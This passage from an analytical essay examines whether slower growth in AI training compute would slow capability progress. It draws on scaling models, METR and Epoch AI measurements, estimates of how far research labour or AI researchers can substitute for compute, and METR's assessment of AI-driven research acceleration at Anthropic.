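The two constant trends don't prove this on their own, because they would look the same if methods improved steadily over time regardless of how much developers spent on experiments. The conclusion depends on the assumption that compute is the only input to new ideas, which excludes contributions from more researchers or from AI systems that do research.

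The assumption that algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows makes a large difference. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.454 and algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year. With a seven-month doubling time, those figures imply that training compute grew 3.9× a year. If compute growth slowed to 2× a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the doubling time in their model would lengthen to 14 months. If algorithms still improved 3.5× a year, it would lengthen only to about nine and a half months.

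Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the model. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had grown 1.6× a year, they found that halving compute growth would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute had been growing much faster than staff, and because staff growth in this version can't speed up to compensate.

They also checked whether s is constant, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that the developer trained with the same methods, so differences within a family should come almost entirely from compute. They plotted time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales, inferring most of the horizons from other benchmarks. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope for both families explained 90.6% of the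 remaining variation (a shared-slope R² of 0.906).

The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, which is less efficient for the largest one. With an adjustment for this, the shared slope explained 94.9% of the variation. A gently flattening curve explained 97.2%, so the returns to compute may be declining.

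The test supports the power law over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only for two model families. It doesn't address the more doubtful assumption that better methods come from experimental compute alone, because methods don't vary within a family.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, reported by The Information in September 2025, for their forecast. Under those projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2029 if the earlier compute trend continued, but in 2033 with the slowdown. The slowdown would delay 80% reliability on those tasks by seven years.

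Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls after the slowdown. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone otherwise due a year later would be one year late, and one due four years later would be four years late. If the returns to compute are also declining, even the ability to do week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

### The speed-up since 2024

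Since 2024, capabilities have improved faster than this model predicts. On METR's revised figures, time horizons for models released since then have doubled about every 3.5 months, half the earlier doubling time. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score among models without reasoning training rose 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, it has risen 14 points a year.

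The estimated size of the speed-up depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's earlier *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the ECI's growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, while growth in time horizons sped up by only 40%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results. For the ECI, time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models, which showed a sudden jump and then progress two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is much stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

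Compute growth did not speed up enough to match the faster progress. If progress is proportional to compute growth on a logarithmic scale, halving the doubling time requires squaring the annual growth factor, so a developer whose compute had grown 4× a year would have needed 16×. OpenAI's computing capacity grew only about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, and its largest training runs have grown about 3× a year since GPT-4.

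The Llama 3.1 family allows a rough estimate of how much factors other than training compute contributed. Its largest model took about 51 times as much compute as its smallest and scores 13.6 points higher on the ECI, or 8 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, 14 points a year equals effective compute growing 56× a year. If training compute grew 3–5× a year, everything else contributed a factor of 11–19, compared with less than 2 at the old pace of 6 points a year. The conversion is crude, but the result is close to Ho's guess of 10× a year.

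Reasoning training probably explains much of it. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. Between GPT-4o's release in May 2024 and GPT-5's in August 2025, OpenAI's best score rose from 129 to 150. That gain would have taken more than three years at the old pace, and it didn't require a larger pre-training run. DeepSeek built R1 by adding reasoning training to V3, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher less than a month after V3's release.

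Epoch AI credits early reasoning models with a roughly tenfold compute saving, which would equal about 8 points on the Llama conversion. By June 2026 the reasoning trend was about 18 points above where the old trend would have been, so the initial move to reasoning models accounts for less than half of the gap. Developers must have kept finding improvements afterwards, whether by scaling up reinforcement learning, using better training tasks or letting models think for longer.

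Part of the speed-up may also come from the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer each question, which training compute doesn't include. OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more compute for each answer, give some idea of the effect. GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.8 to 3.0 points above the ordinary versions released on the same days. That is equivalent to about two or three months of recent progress, too little to explain a trend that has lasted since 2024. But the ordinary versions already reason at length, so the comparison measures only the benefit of adding even more compute.

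The choice of benchmarks probably exaggerates the speed-up. The three measures that accelerated are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems for which models get five attempts and no outside tools. However, only about a year of WeirdML results precedes reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a real acceleration. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. This result reflects the models' ability rather than their rate of improvement, but it is a reason not to treat 14 points a year as the pace of improvement in all kinds of work.

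The speed-up weakens the case for strict proportionality, because capabilities accelerated for about two years while compute did not. But the speed-up could be temporary. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, its compute can no longer grow much faster than the total, and progress might again follow total compute. The ECI showed no slowdown through June 2026, when record-setting models were still close to the 14-point line.

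If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about two years ahead of the old trend. AI would then be able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability around 2027 instead of 2029. A slowdown in compute growth in 2028, as in OpenAI's projections, would come too late to delay that milestone, but it could still delay longer tasks and higher reliability by years.

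## Whether research effort can replace compute

A slowdown in compute would matter less if researchers could make up for it by improving methods faster. In the figures of Whitfill and colleagues, training compute grew 3.9× a year and methods improved 3.5× a year, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew nearly 14× a year. If training compute stopped growing, methods would have to improve nearly 14× a year to keep the same pace, which is 2.1 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. The main version of their model assumes that only compute produces new methods, so it excludes the possibility that more research effort could make up the difference. In practice, a developer could also use more researchers, better researchers or AI systems that do research.

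### How labour and compute combine

To include labour, the equation for new methods needs a second input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

R = [w × E^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

As before, A is the efficiency of methods, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and E is the compute spent on experiments. L is research labour by people or AI, and R is the research effort that labour and compute produce together. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The weight w sets how much compute matters relative to labour.

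The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. When σ is exactly 1, the second equation becomes R = E^w × L^(1−w).

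The table shows how much research effort increases when labour grows but compute stays fixed, starting from equal amounts and equal weights:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10× the labour | 100× | 1,000× | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, even unlimited labour could not make research 2.1 times as fast. Reaching that speed would take 4.4 times as much labour at an elasticity of 1, and about 3.6 times as much at 2. These figures assume that researchers never duplicate work. They also apply only to a single moment, because labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace as ideas become harder to find.

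AI systems that do research could supply that growth, but they also need chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider an AI that can do all of a human researcher's work. A developer can run A × K / c copies, where K is its inference compute and c is the compute that one copy needs at the start. Better methods raise A, so each copy needs less compute. Research labour can therefore grow without new chips, and the additional labour can improve methods further.

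Whether progress then accelerates depends on the elasticity σ. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β. If σ is exactly 1, (1 − w) × λ must exceed β, which is a stricter condition. If σ is below 1, fixed experimental compute eventually limits research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find. For example, with λ at 0.8, β at 0.6 and equal weights, progress would accelerate if σ were 2 but fade if σ were 1.

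### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year, they compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes.

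A second version of the model changes one assumption. An experiment may teach developers little about frontier models unless it is nearly as large as a frontier run, so this version uses the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can afford as the input. Computation became cheaper per unit, but frontier runs grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Developers still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not easily replace these experiments with staff. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour alone achieves nothing.

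The data can't show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had one press report of the ratio between experimental and training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Experimental compute is therefore always a third of training compute in their data. The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the second version, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments that each developer could run.

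The first result also depends on the data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the elasticity to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on how far labour alone can raise research effort. That ceiling would be high, since unlimited labour could still multiply research effort more than 300-fold if labour and compute had equal weights.

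Better records of the same period might not show how easily research labour can replace compute, because the two grew together. If both triple, research effort triples whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites staff growth of 2–3× a year at leading developers and growth of about 3.3× a year in the world's supply of AI chips. Because these rates are so close, an elasticity of 0.5 and one of 2 fit past progress almost equally well.

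Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour, and the cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The changes would have to be large to be informative. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort 1.33× at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and 1.46× at an elasticity of 2, and few managers could judge that difference reliably.

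### Whether fixed compute would hold research back

Without good estimates for AI research, some people have used estimates from other industries. Epoch AI researchers cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing and argued that a similar value in AI would soon stop an acceleration driven by software alone. At that elasticity, if research labour and compute had equal weights and compute stayed fixed, research could become at most six times as fast.

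In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson disputes the comparison with manufacturing. Studies of manufacturing usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of workers to machines, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a developer would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one. Long-run estimates of the elasticity also tend to be higher than short-run ones, possibly because companies eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

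The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that machine learning is an empirical field. Researchers usually can't tell whether an idea works until they run it, which takes compute. They can choose experiments more carefully, but once they have stopped wasting compute, further progress needs more experiments, and the number needed grows as ideas become harder to find.

Davidson replies that better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This doesn't help if the experiments have to keep pace with the frontier, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. But Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of chips over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments,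 yet methods kept improving.

That argument is weaker for the most recent years. OpenAI's computing capacity has lately grown faster than its largest training runs, so the company can run more frontier-sized experiments than before, and capabilities accelerated over the same period.

Davidson concludes that the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. The difference is small at first. Ten times the labour makes research 2.8 times as fast at 0.83 and 3.2 times as fast at 1. With 1,000 times the labour, research is 10 times as fast at 0.83 and 32 times as fast at 1. At 0.83, no amount of labour can make research more than 32 times as fast. Davidson therefore expects a compute bottleneck to matter mainly late in an acceleration, and gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. His elasticity range relies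 partly on his judgement that a ceiling below 10× on research speed is implausible, and a sceptic could accept a ceiling that low.

For the next few years, the ceiling matters less than how much developers would gain from a little more labour or compute than they have now. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means what the developer uses for research. Ten percent more labour would raise that pace by 5.4%, and 10% more compute would raise it by 4.4%. On this view, experiments already need compute, but developers are not yet close to the point where more labour is useless.

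Anthropic's spending suggests a somewhat lower weight for labour. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a developer minimises its costs, each input's weight equals its share of research spending. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research, training and internal use, and $2.9 billion on everything other than compute. Even if all $2.9 billion had gone to researchers, labour's weight would be only 0.41. Ten times the labour would then make research 2.6 times as fast, compared with 3.5 times under Greenblatt's weights.

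### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5–2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

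METR had unusual access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but took no payment. The investigators saw scores for unreleased models, measurements of algorithmic efficiency, training compute by type of work, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

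The public can check much less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

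The benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on which models the analysis includes, and adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. One explanation is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their ability, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

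METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers, but says that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews and informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* With Greenblatt's weights, 12 times the labour would make research 3.9 times as fast.

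The benchmark scores imply a smaller but still large gain. Suppose that Anthropic's training compute kept growing 3.9× a year and its methods had previously improved 3.5× a year, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. For capabilities to progress 1.9 times as fast, methods would have to improve 2.9 times as fast as before. That is more than the 2.1 times needed to make up for a complete stop in the growth of training compute. If capabilities progressed only 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's lower estimate, methods would have improved 1.8 times as fast, slightly too little to make up for such a stop.

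However, nobody has observed this speed-up on a fixed amount of compute. METR ruled out an acceleration in the growth of training compute, but training compute was still growing, and so was the compute available for experiments and AI agents. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about five times as much on compute for research, training and internal use as it had a year earlier. With a weight of 0.45 on compute, five times as much research compute would double research effort without any additional labour, though some of that gain would only offset ideas becoming harder to find.

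Tadepalli makes a related criticism of METR's 80% figure. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a developer has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. Counting this growth in compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Under Greenblatt's weights, labour alone would have to increase 3.5 times to double the pace of research, but doubling labour is enough if compute doubles too. Compute then supplies 45% of the gain, and some of the remainder comes from newly hired staff. Tadepalli's argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to check how much compute went into experiments.

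METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. For these reasons, and because the forecast covers a year in which Anthropic expects to receive many more chips, the finding is weak evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing.

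In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### How well AI does research

A large increase in the productivity of individual researchers can produce a smaller increase in progress, because research also depends on compute. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in a note for METR (2026) that this plausibly implies that researchers had become more than twice as productive, unless much of the code is verbose or barely useful. Kwa guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research as a whole to go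 twice as fast. Greenblatt's weights give the same figure.

AI is also much better at some parts of research than at others. Cunningham and colleagues review test results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026. Models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but they solved few complex debugging problems. These results are hard to put on a common scale, and benchmark questions differ from the problems of training a real model. Studies of whole research projects are also mixed. Si and colleagues found in 2025 that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, while Trehan and Chopra found in 2026 that AI had weaknesses in both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. This unevenness fits METR's finding that Anthropic's gains come mainly from AI assisting people.

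Judgement matters most for replacing compute, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. Favaro and Clark compared people's research decisions with Claude's in a 2026 article for Anthropic, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025.

That comparison doesn't show how much compute the better decisions would save. If they let a developer learn as much from half the compute, the effect would be the same as doubling its chips for experiments. At Greenblatt's weight for compute, research would then go about 1.4 times as fast. Each further gain of this kind would be harder, because a developer that already chooses experiments well has less waste to remove.

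Research requires optimisation, debugging and choosing experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. More efficient AI increases the work done on tasks that AI can already perform, while more capable AI reduces the number of tasks left to humans. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and no other task could substitute for it, research could become at most ten times as fast, even if AI finished everything else instantly. By design, the model excludes compute shortages, which could lower the limit further.

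### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs, so their condition describes progress on fixed compute:

return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from methods > 1

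The return to research is the rate at which methods improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Both rates are assumed to be 3× a year, so the return is 1. A tenfold increase in effective compute is estimated to add about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of capability. Under these assumptions, progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than 15%.

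Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with progress since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the first version of its coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them four times as productive, a compound gain of 9% per point if AI provided no benefit at the start. That feedback is too weak to meet the threshold, even using the fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. However, they expect the gain per point to be rising.

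The threshold is sensitive to two of the inputs. If methods improve 10× a year, as Anson Ho guesses, each improvement in research effort has about twice the effect. On the other hand, the 15 points may be too many. They come from a comparison across models, which may credit compute with gains from better methods, whereas the Llama 3.1 models gained only about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Changing these assumptions gives:

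| Improvement in methods per year | ECI points per tenfold increase in effective compute | Research gain required per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15 | 15% |
| 10× | 15 | 7% |
| 3× | 8 | 29% |
| 10× | 8 | 14% |

The estimated gain of 9% per point exceeds the requirement only in the second row. If labour accounts for 55% of research at the margin, the actual gain was closer to 5% per point, which is too low in every row. But the estimate averages over a period that began when AI was hardly useful for research. According to The Indian Express, the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report have since doubled within a few months, from about 6 times with Claude Mythos 5 to 12 times with the newer internal model. Taken at face value, this doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5, or less than about 2.5 points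 higher after allowing for labour's 55% share.

Progress could also meet the condition for a while and then slow down. AI may speed up work that software can check automatically, such as making programs run faster, more than it helps with new model designs. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute needed to train a model. If AI makes the first a thousand times as efficient but leaves the second unchanged, the total compute falls by just under half. Further work on the first process saves almost no compute until AI can improve the second. Some methods also have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's peak speed can't become more than twice as fast on that chip.

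Training compute may be the hardest kind of compute to replace. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the largest savings from better methods appear only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the equation C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods don't raise capability until training compute increases, so AI researchers who discovered them would still have to wait for more chips.

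Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more optimistic explanation of the same evidence. Developers may have found methods that favour large models because they expected to train ever larger ones and had little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, they would search for methods that work at a fixed size, though nobody yet knows how many such methods exist.
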